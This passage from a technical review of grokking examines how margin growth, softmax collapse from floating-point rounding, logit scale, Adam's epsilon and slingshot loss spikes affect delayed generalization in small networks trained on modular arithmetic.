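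They assume that a flat boundary through the origin separates the two classes with the widest possible gap, so the right value of the constant term $b$ is zero. Early in training, all the examples influence $b$. Later, only the support vectors, the examples closest to the boundary, do. If the support vectors from one class exert more total pull than those from the other, $b$ drifts away from zero, which they call unlearning. The shifted boundary can still separate the training classes, but new inputs that fall in the gap between them may end up on the wrong side.

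The boundary does return toward the origin. Its distance from the origin is $|b|$ divided by the length of $w$, and $b$ settles at a finite value while $w$ keeps growing, roughly as $\ln t$. Once $b$ has settled, halving the error requires doubling $\ln t$, which means squaring the number of steps. For example, the error at step 1,000,000 is still half the error at step 1,000.

An imbalance among the support vectors causes the delay here, and the gap between the classes has a fixed width. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2025), Beck, Levi and Bar-Sinai study logistic regression on data that a flat boundary can only just separate. Vedantam and colleagues place the delay in this setting near the threshold of separability. According to Gning and Dohmatob, nearly flat directions in the loss slow the optimization there.

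Margins can also grow extremely slowly in nonlinear networks. Lyu's team trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97 without weight decay, raising the learning rate as the loss fell to keep training from stalling. Test accuracy climbed from near 0 to 100% between times $10^{100}$ and $10^{10{,}000}$. No run with an ordinary learning rate could last that long, so margin growth alone is unlikely to explain why the networks of Power and colleagues generalized within a million steps without weight decay.

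Label noise can create a late bias that acts faster. In an appendix, Lyu's team applies earlier results on a training procedure that adds fresh random noise to each label at every step. After the model with squared weights $u_k^2-v_k^2$ has fitted its data, the noise pushes it toward solutions where the loss curves less steeply, and these generalize when few inputs matter. Fitting takes on the order of $1/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and generalizing takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$. At a learning rate of 0.001, that means thousands of steps to fit and millions to generalize.

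### Modular arithmetic without a neural network

None of the linear models learns modular arithmetic. In their 2024 paper *Emergence in Non-Neural Models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues showed that a recursive feature machine does, and that it groks. This kernel method repeatedly fits a predictor, measures which directions in the input change the prediction most, and rescales the inputs to emphasize those directions. It has no layers and doesn't learn its features by gradient descent.

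Gning and Dohmatob report that the model generalizes as a block-circulant pattern emerges in its learned features. In this pattern, each row of a block repeats the row above, shifted by one place. This suits modular addition, where adding one to every number changes the answers in a regular way.

The result supports the view that arithmetic networks generalize late because they are slow to find suitable features. The training process is also hard to describe as two circuits whose logits add together, since each round fits a new predictor and discards the old one, though a good set of features does replace a poor one.

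### Whether these models contain a contest

A defender of circuit competition can reply that signal and nuisance directions also compete, on a small scale. This fits Gning and Dohmatob's model well. They call it a competition themselves, and they based it on work by Merrill and others that attributes grokking on sparse parity to competition between a dense subnetwork and a sparse one. In their model, the nuisance weights shrink because the core feature grows, so the core feature displaces them in the strict sense.

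The model also produces displacement without weight decay, which the theory of circuit efficiency lacks. The generalizing part and the nuisance weights compete to fit the same labels, and each leaves less error for the other. The generalizing part displaces the nuisance weights because the noise cannot fit every example, even though the nuisance weights are more efficient. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, they need a squared norm of about 9 to fit most of the labels, whereas the generalizing part needs 200 to produce the right output.

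The reply fails for ridge regression. The parameters in the undetermined directions have no effect on the training outputs, so they cannot be memorizing the training data. They shrink at a rate that does not depend on what the rest of the model learns, and they do not affect how fast the rest learns. The model generalizes using the same parameters that fit the training data, once the random initial values in the undetermined directions have decayed. Ridge regression therefore proves that a long delay does not require competing mechanisms.

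One can still object that this delay has little in common with grokking on modular arithmetic, and the evidence partly supports that objection. Dataset size affects ridge regression differently, and in the Gaussian experiments there was almost nothing to learn. Mallinar's result is closer to the original phenomenon, but it is experimental and gives no formula for the delay.

The theorems also don't apply to the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. The sharp-switch theorem requires homogeneity, which the transformer's attention layer lacks. The model's cross-entropy loss violates the boundedness condition of Boursier and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues also trained the model with AdamW, while all the proofs assume plain gradient descent, its continuous limit or, in one case, gradient descent with noisy labels.

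## Softmax collapse and the growth of logits

Nanda and colleagues found that their one-layer transformer did not grok without weight decay. This is puzzling because cross-entropy should always leave some gradient to keep the weights moving. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace the failure to rounding errors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so once a network is confident enough about a training example, the computed loss on that example is exactly zero.

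Their explanation has two parts, which rest on different evidence. Rounding errors in the loss, which they call softmax collapse, explain why some networks never generalize. Naive loss minimization, in which training lowers the loss by enlarging all the logits without changing any answer, explains why other networks generalize late. If this is right, weight decay helps by keeping the logits small, whether or not it favors one circuit over another.

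### Rounding errors in the loss

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant binary digits. The common 32-bit format, float32, has 24 of these digits, so neighboring numbers just above 1 are $2^{-23}$ apart, or about 0.00000012. If a program adds a much smaller number to 1, the result rounds back to 1. Prieto's team calls this an absorption error. It happens even though float32 can accurately store the small number on its own, down to about $10^{-38}$.

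The softmax function contains a sum of this kind. Standard software first subtracts the largest logit from all the others, to keep the exponentials from overflowing. If the correct logit $z_y$ is the largest, the loss on one example is then

$$\mathcal L=\ln(1+e^{-m}),\qquad e^{-m}=\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j-z_y},$$

where $m$ is the lead of the correct logit over all the others combined. The gradient for the correct logit is

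$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_y}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}-1 .$$

When $e^{-m}$ is too small to change the 1 it is added to, the computed loss is $\ln 1=0$ and the computed gradient for the correct logit is $1-1=0$. The exact gradient is about $-e^{-m}$, which is tiny but would still raise the correct logit. The gradients for the wrong logits remain nonzero because the software computes them without adding them to 1.

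*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives an example with three classes and logits of 9, −9 and −9. The true loss is about 0.00000003, but standard float32 software returns zero for both the loss and its gradient with respect to the correct logit.

The lead at which collapse begins depends on the number format. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, put it at $23\ln 2$ for float32, about 16, which corresponds to the full gap between 1 and the next number. Barron's team puts it at 16.6, which corresponds to half that gap, because computers round to the nearest number. The same two calculations for other formats give these values:

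| Format | Significant binary digits | Lead, using the full gap | Lead, using half the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| float16 | 11 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| float32 | 24 | 15.9 | 16.6 |
| float64 | 53 | 36.0 | 36.7 |

These are leads over all the wrong answers combined. For addition modulo 113, if the 112 wrong answers have equal logits, the correct logit has to lead each of them by another $\ln 112$, or about 4.7. The total lead needed in float32 is then about 21.4, provided the software adds up the small terms before adding the 1.

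### Where learning stops

Prieto's team trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113, without weight decay, and recorded the share of training examples in softmax collapse. Test accuracy never improved when the training set contained 40% of the pairs. With larger training sets, it started to rise but stopped when collapse set in. It stopped rising later when they computed the softmax in float64 than in float32, and earlier in float16.

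This may explain why weight decay matters more on smaller datasets. A small training set is easier to fit, so the logits reach the collapse threshold sooner, possibly before the network begins to generalize. With 40% of the pairs used for training, even float64 ran out of precision too soon.

The same pattern appeared when the team replaced AdamW with gradient descent and divided each step by the size of the gradient, so the pattern doesn't depend on an adaptive optimizer. To try to cause the failure directly, they took a network that was generalizing and, from epoch 6,000 on, multiplied its correct logits by zero inside the loss, which cuts off the correct-class gradient. Generalization stopped. The intervention imitates collapse only roughly, because it also changes the probabilities of the wrong answers and therefore their gradients.

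Rounding can stop training in other places too. With plain gradient descent on 30% of the pairs, the updates became so small that subtracting them left many weights unchanged, so Prieto and colleagues could not demonstrate grokking with plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate. In some runs with Adam, learning stopped before collapse because of $\epsilon$, a small constant that Adam adds to the recent size of the gradient before dividing by it. A simple rewrite of PyTorch's log-softmax function let networks keep learning for a while after the loss had reached exactly zero, which the team attributes to a quirk in how PyTorch computes gradients.

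### Lowering the loss by scaling

The logits get so large because increasing them continues to lower the cross-entropy loss after the network classifies every training example correctly. In a homogeneous network with $L$ layers, multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies every logit by $c^L$ without changing any predictions.

For example, if a network with three layers of weights gives the correct answer a logit 10 higher than each of the 112 others, the loss is 0.005. Increasing every weight by 10% multiplies the logits by $1.1^3$, or 1.33, so the gap grows to 13.3 and the loss drops to 0.0002, even though the network has learned nothing new about addition.

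Prieto and colleagues use the term "naive loss minimization" for any update that lowers the loss by multiplying all the logits by the same number above 1. In a homogeneous network, moving the weights further along their current direction scales the logits this way. Networks with bias terms are not homogeneous, but scaling up their last layer has the same effect.

They measured how closely training updates followed this direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and, in a space with many dimensions, close to 0 for unrelated ones. After the networks had fitted their training data, the similarity rose to as much as 0.9 in the output layers but was lower in earlier layers. In a one-layer transformer, it was highest in the matrices that encode the input symbols and those that produce the logits.

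When the cosine between an update and the weights is 0.9, scaling the weights accounts for 81% of the update's squared length. The remaining component is still 44% as long as the whole update, so it could still contribute to useful learning. Earlier theory also predicts that the gradient aligns with the weights while the network's margin keeps improving. The measured cosine shows that much of each update goes into scaling, but an intervention is needed to show that scaling delays generalization.

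### Training without collapse

To prevent collapse, Prieto's team replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. They call the result StableMax:

$$p_c=\frac{s(z_c)}{\sum_{c'}s(z_{c'})},\qquad s(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & x\ge 0\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & x<0 .\end{cases}$$

Suppose the correct logit is 20 and the other 112 are −20. An ordinary float32 softmax has already collapsed, but StableMax gives the correct answer a probability of only 80%, so the loss is still large. With StableMax, the correct logit would have to reach about 43,000, and the others −43,000, before float32 rounded away the other classes' contribution to the sum.

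With StableMax and no regularization, the two-hidden-layer network grokked on modular arithmetic and sparse parity, including on the 40% training set where softmax had failed. The weight norm rose substantially as the network generalized, as it did in the squared-error networks of Kumar's team. This counts against explanations that need a falling or penalized norm.

The networks also grokked when the team restrained the softmax in other ways, either by penalizing the size of the logits or by replacing the exponential with the quadratic $1+x+x^2/2$. Dividing the logits by 100,000 only postponed collapse. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct answer slightly below 1, prevented collapse but also kept the network from generalizing fully.

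In the successful StableMax runs, removing collapse allowed a network that otherwise never generalized to do so, but still after a delay. Collapse therefore cannot be the cause of the delay.

StableMax removes the rounding error but also changes the loss, which makes the result harder to interpret. With the correct logit at $x$ and the others at $-x$, the loss falls roughly as $112/(1+x)^2$, whereas under softmax it falls exponentially. Gradients therefore stay much larger late in training, and training may also converge to different solutions.

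### An exact softmax

Barron and colleagues made that change in October 2026. They keep $e^{-m}$ separate from the 1 and compute the gradient of the correct logit as

$$-\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}} .$$

This is mathematically equal to the standard expression, but when the denominator rounds to 1, the numerator still holds the small value. It stays accurate up to a lead of about 88 in float32. (The code printed in an earlier version of the paper failed when all logits but one were effectively minus infinity. The authors' own experiments used different code.)

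They tested the repair without weight decay on a two-layer network that learned $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97. Test accuracy rose to 61% by about step 1,250 with both the standard and the repaired loss. At that point the standard loss reached the collapse threshold, and test accuracy fell to 23%. With the repaired loss, it kept rising to 85%. On $a^3+b$, test accuracy with the standard loss fell similarly, from 60% to 21%.

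This is the best evidence that rounding error can keep a network from generalizing, because the two runs minimize the same mathematical function. The case differs from the original puzzle, though, because test accuracy was already well above chance when the rounding error began. Barron's team ran the repaired loss on addition modulo 113 with a weight decay of 1, so their accuracy results don't show whether exact gradients alone would make Nanda's transformer grok.

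The fall to 23% also shows that a network can keep changing after collapse. Liu, Cao and colleagues argue, against Prieto's team, that the wrong-class gradients that survive collapse keep moving the weights and, with Adam, can lead to sudden loss spikes. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, a network trained on modular division without weight decay went through repeated spikes and still reached 100% test accuracy after 500,000 steps. Collapse can therefore stop a network from generalizing in a short run even if it would generalize with longer training.

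### Removing the scaling

Prieto's team tested naive loss minimization with a modified optimizer, written ⊥Grad and pronounced "ortho-grad". It removes the part of the gradient $g$ that points along the weights $\theta$ and follows only the rest:

$$g_\perp=g-\frac{\theta\cdot g}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta .$$

Any nonzero $g_\perp$ still lowers the loss if the step is small enough. With this change to gradient descent, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 iterations, without weight decay. There was no long wait between fitting and generalizing. On addition, the corresponding version of AdamW generalized sooner than ordinary AdamW with the best weight decay the team could find. (Stronger decay shortened the delay at first, but a decay of 8 prevented full generalization.)

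The result fits their explanation of the delay, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the delay depends on the weight norm. A step perpendicular to the weights barely changes their norm, so ⊥Grad is close to training at a fixed norm, which had already nearly removed the delay in *Omnigrok*. The same caveat applies, since the network may never form the early solution that ordinary training produces.

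Prieto and colleagues also removed the delay by making the data harder to memorize. The usual input for modular addition represents each number as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in that number's position and zeros elsewhere. They instead gave each number a random 14-bit string. Training and test accuracy then rose together without regularization. They conclude that the delay comes from how easily the network overfits, not from modular addition itself. But the new inputs also overlap, which changes how learning one pair affects the answers for other pairs. The shift from lazy to rich training could also explain the result.

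### The size of the logits at a fixed norm

Truong (2026) separates the effect of logit size from that of the weight norm in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* In the earlier clamping study, a higher norm lengthened the delay before generalization, but a higher norm usually means larger logits too. Truong therefore held the norm fixed and varied the size of the logits by dividing them by a constant, the temperature, before computing the loss.

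The network had two layers and trained on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 59, with cross-entropy loss and weight decay. The table gives medians over 12 random starts. The norm is relative to its value when an unclamped network generalized. The logit scale is the typical length of the logit vector, after division by the temperature, when the network generalized.

| Held norm | Temperature | Logit scale | Steps until generalization |
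| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

Raising the norm by 15% made the network take 3.4 times as long to generalize. Restoring the original logit scale while keeping the norm high removed 83% of the extra time, or 89% for modulus 97. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed, so the temperature affected the wait after memorization. In a transformer without layer normalization, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.7 at the higher norm cut the time to generalize from about 16,100 steps to 3,500.

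This supports the claim that large logits delay generalization even without collapse. Truong repeated the run at the 15% higher norm in float64, and the network took nearly the same time to generalize, with no collapsed examples in either format. At a norm 25% above the reference value, 31% of the examples collapsed in float32, and the network generalized after about 25,000 steps. In float64 it did not generalize within 60,000 steps. Here rounding error made the network generalize sooner, the opposite of what Prieto's team saw without weight decay. Rounding error may also explain why the earlier clamping study found that the time to generalize grew more slowly at the highest norms.

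A further test shows that the current size of the logits matters, not just whether training is still enlarging them. Truong trained networks to step 800, after they had memorized the training data, and continued training from identical copies. A copy whose norm was held at its current value took another 7,200 steps to generalize, while one held at a norm lower by a factor of 1.15 took 1,525. A free copy, whose norm fell under weight decay, took 4,225. Preventing further growth of the weights therefore did not end the delay, although one might expect it to if naive loss minimization were the only cause.

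The temperature result seems to conflict with the transformer experiments of Singh and colleagues, where networks with a larger output multiplier generalized sooner. Dividing the logits by a temperature is the same as using a smaller multiplier. The results may differ because Singh's team left the norm free. Their networks could compensate for a small multiplier by growing larger weights, whereas Truong's could not.

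With squared-error loss, raising the norm by 15% made the network take only 1.7 to 1.9 times as long to generalize. Changing the temperature barely affected the logit scale, because the targets fix how large the outputs should be. Truong concludes that the norm affects the delay through some other mechanism with this loss, but does not identify it.

### What weight decay does to the logits

In Prieto's account, weight decay shrinks the weights along the same direction in which naive loss minimization grows them. At first the loss falls quickly enough to outweigh the growing penalty on the weights. Later, further scaling raises the penalty more than it lowers the loss, so only updates in other directions still reduce the total. The network then starts to generalize. The delay is the time it takes to reach this balance. ⊥Grad can avoid this delay because it never scales the weights.

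This may also explain why a penalty on the absolute values of the parameters didn't produce grokking in Nanda's transformer. Scaling enlarges each weight in proportion to its size, and ordinary weight decay also shrinks each weight in proportion to its size. A penalty on absolute values shrinks every weight by the same amount, so it may be too weak to keep the large ones from growing.

The account also covers the two-stage rise in test accuracy that *Omnigrok* reported for handwritten digits with cross-entropy and greatly enlarged initial weights. Prieto's team reproduced the effect with 200 training images and found that nearly every example was in collapse from the start. As weight decay slowly reduced the weight norm, fewer examples collapsed and test accuracy rose again. Without weight decay, the share of collapsed examples reached 100% and test accuracy did not rise a second time.

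With AdamW, however, weight decay does not necessarily prevent collapse. Because the optimizer rescales its steps, a weight moves about as far under a tiny gradient as under a large one, as long as the gradient is well above $\epsilon$. Barron and colleagues calculate that the logits stop growing only when the gradients, which shrink as $e^{-m}$, have fallen to around $\epsilon$. This happens at

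$$m\approx\ln(1/\epsilon).$$

For the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, the lead is 18.4, just above the float32 threshold of 16.6. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-7}$ lowers the lead to 16.1, just below the threshold. A tenfold change in $\epsilon$, which most people leave at its default, can therefore determine whether a network with weight decay collapses.

They tested this on a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 31 from half the pairs, with a weight decay of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$. After 10,000 epochs, the averages were as follows:

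| Loss | Precision | Test accuracy | Final lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repaired | float32 | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Standard | bfloat16 | 93.3% ± 7.4 | 5.1 |
| Standard | float32 | 94.3% ± 5.4 | 13.0 |
| Standard | float64 | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 17.9 |
| StableMax | float32 | 97.3% ± 4.7 | 3,200 |

Collapse made these networks somewhat worse but didn't stop them from generalizing, even in bfloat16, where collapse begins at a lead of 5.5. The gap between StableMax and the repaired loss is also uncertain, because each setting had only three to five runs and the results varied widely. The networks generalized while rounding errors continued, so weight decay evidently helps them in some way besides preventing those errors.

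### Squared error and deeper networks

Squared-error loss does not keep falling as outputs grow, and it contains no softmax that could collapse. Prieto and colleagues offer this as the reason Gromov, Kumar's team and others saw grokking without regularization when they used squared error.

But those networks had a single hidden layer. When Prieto's team used more hidden layers, the networks did not generalize in the same settings. Varying the output scale $\alpha$ changed how soon they fitted the training data, but no value made them grok. The team got the same result with cross-entropy and no regularization.

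Softmax collapse can explain why the deeper networks fail to generalize with cross-entropy, but not why they fail with squared error, which avoids both collapse and endless logit growth. Something else must keep them from generalizing in that case, and Prieto and colleagues do not say what.

### Outside the grokking tasks

StableMax often lowers accuracy on ordinary tasks. When Prieto's team used it to train an image classifier on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 65.9%. With StableMax, a small language model's top five guesses included the right next word 51.9% of the time, down from 60.5%. ⊥Grad improved accuracy on one image dataset, CIFAR-100, from 60.0% to 62.7%, and made little difference on the others.

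Softmax collapse does occur in language models. Liu, Cao and colleagues trained one with 110 million parameters and no weight decay, and about 4,000 of the 130,000 words and word fragments in each training step had a loss of exactly zero. Many were parts of fixed phrases, such as "example.org". Rounding error limited the growth of the logits in this model. Their average after 100,000 steps was 183, compared with 498 when the loss was computed in float64. The researchers attribute the growth to the uneven frequencies of words.

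### What the network learns once it can

Prieto and colleagues suggest that gradient descent leads to grokking unless softmax collapse stops it. This does not explain why continued training would find a rule that works on unseen pairs. A nonzero gradient keeps the weights changing, but many solutions fit the training data, and most of them fail on unseen pairs.

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* describes margin growth as a possible late bias without weight decay, but notes that the transition may be less sharp. With ordinary cross-entropy, the margin grew extremely slowly. StableMax may speed up this growth by keeping the gradients large, but its loss is different, so the usual margin theory doesn't directly apply.

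In a network that grokked with StableMax and no weight decay, the output weights consisted mostly of a few frequencies, much like those in the trigonometric circuit that Nanda and colleagues found. Prieto's team calls this evidence very superficial, since they looked only at the frequencies in the output layer and did not work out the algorithm. It still suggests that the periodic structure can form without weight decay to clear away a memorizing circuit. They did not measure whether the network had a memorizing circuit, or what happened to it as the weights grew.

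## Loss spikes under adaptive optimizers

Without weight decay, a network trained with Adam may go through repeated sudden jumps in training loss long after it has fitted its data. In many experiments the network generalizes during these jumps, so they might cause the delayed generalization. If so, an instability of the optimizer can explain grokking without a second circuit.

### How Adam sets its step

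Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient $g$ and one of the gradient's square:

$$m\leftarrow\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}.$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ determine how quickly the averages forget old gradients, and $\epsilon$ is usually $10^{-8}$. (The formula leaves out weight decay and a correction that matters only in the first steps.)

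If the gradient holds steady, $m$ equals $g$ and $\sqrt v$ equals its size, so the parameter moves by $\eta|g|/(|g|+\epsilon)$ per step. With a learning rate of 0.001, this gives:

| Size of a steady gradient | Factor that multiplies it | Resulting step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 | 990 | 0.00099 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 50,000 | 0.0005 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 99,000 | 0.00001 |

The factor is at most $\eta/\epsilon$, which is 100,000 here. After many steps with tiny gradients it is close to that maximum, but the steps are small because the gradients are far below $\epsilon$. If a gradient of $10^{-7}$ then appears, the parameter moves by a sizable fraction of the full learning rate, whereas plain gradient descent would move it by only $10^{-10}$.

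### The slingshot cycle

*The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) described loss spikes in a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 parameters, trained to do division modulo 97 using Adam and no weight decay. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but accuracy on held-out pairs only began to improve after step 100,000.

In between, the norm of the last layer's weights went through a cycle. It grew rapidly while the training loss stayed close to zero and the features, the inputs to that layer, barely changed. Then the network suddenly misclassified some training examples, the loss spiked, the norm stopped growing, and the features changed quickly. After a plateau, the norm began to grow again. One full cycle, from growth to plateau, is called a slingshot.

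Thilak's team found slingshots in many other settings. They occurred in image classifiers trained on small samples of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, including a vision transformer, a convolutional network and a six-layer network with no nonlinearity. The optimizers Adam, AdamW and RMSProp all produced them. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, did not, and neither did Adagrad, an adaptive optimizer that adds up past squared gradients without discounting older ones.

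### Slingshots and grokking together

Thilak and colleagues trained a transformer on 18 arithmetic datasets, including addition, division and several polynomials, and it had slingshots and generalized on all of them. They report that without explicit regularization, grokking occurred "almost exclusively" at the onset of slingshots and never occurred without them. In a wider sweep of settings, some runs had slingshots but did not grok.

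Raising $\epsilon$ suppressed the slingshots. On the division task, smaller values produced more slingshot cycles and earlier generalization. With $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalized after 500,000 steps.

Raising $\epsilon$ also slows all learning from small gradients, so this result may not be evidence that slingshots cause generalization. For a steady gradient of $10^{-8}$, changing $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ cuts the step from 0.0005 to about 0.000001. The network may have failed to generalize because its weights had almost stopped changing.

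The comparison with gradient descent has a similar weakness. Thilak's team trained the transformer on division for 1.5 million steps using gradient descent with momentum, at three learning rates, and saw neither slingshots nor generalization. But switching from Adam to gradient descent changes every step of training, so the lack of slingshots may not be why the model failed to generalize.

The link between slingshots and test accuracy was weaker on photographs. Vision transformers trained on 10,000 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images usually reached their best test accuracy after the first slingshot began, but some reached it before.

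### Curvature or rounding

Thilak and colleagues suspected that the norm grows until the loss surface is too sharply curved for the optimizer to remain stable, and the weights then jump elsewhere. On a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent converges if the largest curvature is below $2/\eta$, which is 2,000 at a learning rate of 0.001. A simplified version of Adam is guaranteed to converge if the curvature is below $2\epsilon/\eta$, or 0.00002. The curvature along the direction of the update did peak when the norm stopped growing. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, that the smallest curvature, normally near zero, became negative during slingshots.

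A peak in curvature could result from the jump rather than cause it. Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformers usually trained without slingshots, but they could induce them by computing the loss at lower precision, which hints at another cause.

Liu, Cao and colleagues tested the opposite change. They kept the network's parameters in float32 and converted only the logits to float64 before computing the loss, and the spikes disappeared. Since this hardly changes the loss surface, the spikes must depend on rounding in the loss. In a very narrow network, spikes occurred both early and late in training, but only the late ones disappeared in float64, so the early ones probably came from curvature.

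Liu's team also proves that the curvature of cross-entropy vanishes as the predicted probabilities approach the labels, provided the network's derivatives stay bounded. They conclude that curvature cannot explain late spikes. The proof is weaker evidence than the precision test, because the curvature at which Adam becomes unstable may also be extremely low.

### How rounding inflates the features

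Liu, Cao and colleagues start their explanation with the last layer, which has a weight vector $W_k$ for each class $k$. The logit for class $k$ is $z_k=W_k\cdot h$, where $h$ is the feature vector. The gradient of the loss with respect to $W_k$ is $(p_k-y_k)h$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the labels each sum to 1, so these gradients sum to zero over the classes, and gradient descent never changes the average weight vector, $W_G$.

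Softmax collapse breaks this rule, because rounding removes the correct class's gradient but leaves the others. The sum is then $\delta h$, where $\delta$ is the total probability of the wrong classes. With $K$ classes, and with $\mu_G$ for the average feature vector, each step changes the two averages as follows:

$$W_G\leftarrow W_G-\frac{\eta\delta}{K}\,\mu_G,\qquad \mu_G\leftarrow\mu_G-\eta\delta\,W_G .$$

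The first equation pushes $W_G$ away from $\mu_G$. Once $W_G$ is not zero, the second pushes $\mu_G$ away from $W_G$. The two vectors come to point in opposite directions, and each step multiplies their lengths by

$$1+\frac{\eta\delta}{\sqrt K}.$$

Liu's team calls this exponential growth numerical feature inflation. In their networks, the cosine between the two averages did approach −1.

The size of Adam's step matters because it affects how quickly the averages grow. With 97 classes and a $\delta$ of $10^{-7}$, the averages would take about 70 billion steps to double at a learning rate of 0.001, but about 680 at the ceiling of 100,000.

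The derivation assumes that all examples of a class have nearly the same features, that the class averages are evenly spread around $\mu_G$, and that the weight vectors, once $W_G$ is subtracted, line up with the class averages. This arrangement is called neural collapse, and trained classifiers often approach it. The derivation also assumes that the classes are equally common in each batch and that $W_G$ is perpendicular to the directions that separate them. Finally, it assumes that features can move freely along their gradients, although in a real network they change only through shared parameters. Liu and colleagues warn that this last assumption may fail in shallow networks, which might be why one-layer transformers rarely have slingshots.

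Finally, $\delta$ must change slowly. If it falls in proportion to $1/t$, the growth is only polynomial. This matches the CIFAR-10 result for a ResNet18, in which $\delta$ kept falling quickly and no spikes occurred. The other four architectures tested had spikes in all 20 runs, five for each.

### From inflation to a spike

The inflation doesn't immediately change any predictions, because it adds the same large negative amount, $W_G\cdot\mu_G$, to every logit. But $\delta$ is larger for examples close to a decision boundary, so their features move faster than the rest. Examples of the same class spread apart. Eventually the correct logit's lead on some of them falls back below the collapse threshold, and their correct-class gradient returns all at once.

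Liu's team estimated the resulting step from an average gradient of $3\times10^{-9}$ before the spike and a returning gradient of $1.19\times10^{-7}$. With $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$, one step of Adam gives $m=1.46\times10^{-8}$ and $\sqrt v=2.7\times10^{-8}$, so the parameter moves by about 0.0004. In the last layer of the real network, the updates at the spike did cluster around ±0.0004. Typical updates before the spike were about 0.00001, roughly 40 times smaller, though elsewhere the team puts the typical ratio at about 50.

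The estimate explains the size of the step at the spike but not how small the earlier steps were. A steady gradient of $3\times10^{-9}$ would produce steps of 0.00023. Steps of 0.00001 correspond to gradients of about $10^{-10}$, so most parameters probably had gradients much smaller than the average.

A step of 0.0004 is smaller than the learning rate of 0.001, so it is large only compared with the steps just before it. But many parameters move by this much at once, and the predictions become almost random. The logits quickly return to their earlier size, while the parameter norms stay roughly where they were. Liu and colleagues guess that the jump disrupts the alignment between the earlier layers and the inputs, but they did not test this.

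Several experiments support parts of this explanation:

- Once the training loss had reached exactly zero, Liu's team replaced Adam with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 100,000. A spike came at about the same epoch as with Adam, but the network never recovered. A huge step size is therefore enough for the first spike, and Adam's ability to adapt allows the cycle to repeat.
- Subtracting the average logit gradient from each logit's gradient, which makes them sum to zero again, eliminated the spikes. This also returns a small part of the missing gradient to the correct class, so it does not isolate the effect of the sum.
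- Batch normalization, which subtracts each feature's average over the batch, eliminated the spikes when applied just before the last layer. The network stayed in softmax collapse with a loss of zero. This is the best evidence for the feedback loop, since collapse continued but the average feature vector could no longer grow.

Barron and colleagues also attribute the spikes to collapse and Adam's shrunken denominator, but their explanation does not need the exponential loop. While nearly all examples are in collapse, $v$ decays, and either weight decay or the remaining wrong-class gradients eventually pull a few examples back below the threshold. This explanation covers networks with weight decay, which Liu's team did not study.

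Slingshots are rare in ordinary training partly because the batches are small and random. In a convolutional network trained on batches of 256 images, about half the examples were in collapse after a million steps, but the loss did not spike. The other examples still had normal gradients, which kept Adam's averages from decaying.

### Test accuracy without the spikes

In the modular division run of Liu, Cao and colleagues, test accuracy rose in steps, one with each spike. They suggest that each spike pushes the network out of its current solution and lets training resume elsewhere, perhaps in a flatter region that generalizes better. But the same pattern would appear if spikes and generalization had a common cause. Test accuracy in the runs where float64 removed the spikes would help test their suggestion, but they do not discuss it.

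Barron and colleagues made that comparison in other networks, using their exact softmax. With a weight decay of 1, the one-layer transformer on addition modulo 31 no longer had spikes and generalized sooner in all five runs. It also ended with higher test accuracy, so the spikes were harmful in this network.

The effect of removing the spikes also depends on the method. With $\epsilon$ lowered to $10^{-12}$, average test accuracy was 96.4% with the standard loss, which produced spikes, and 99.6% with the exact softmax, which prevented them. The zero-sum correction from Liu's team also prevents spikes, but accuracy with it was only 48.9% because it leaves too little gradient on the correct logit for learning to continue. Someone who had tried only this correction might have wrongly concluded that the network needed the spikes.

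Without weight decay, the two-layer network on $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97 lost most of its test accuracy in a single spike, and it kept improving when the exact softmax prevented the spike. This experiment is the closest test of the original claim, because the network was trained with cross-entropy loss, an adaptive optimizer and no regularization. But test accuracy was already well above chance before the spike, so the experiment can't show whether a spike could help a network that has been stuck near chance for 100,000 steps.

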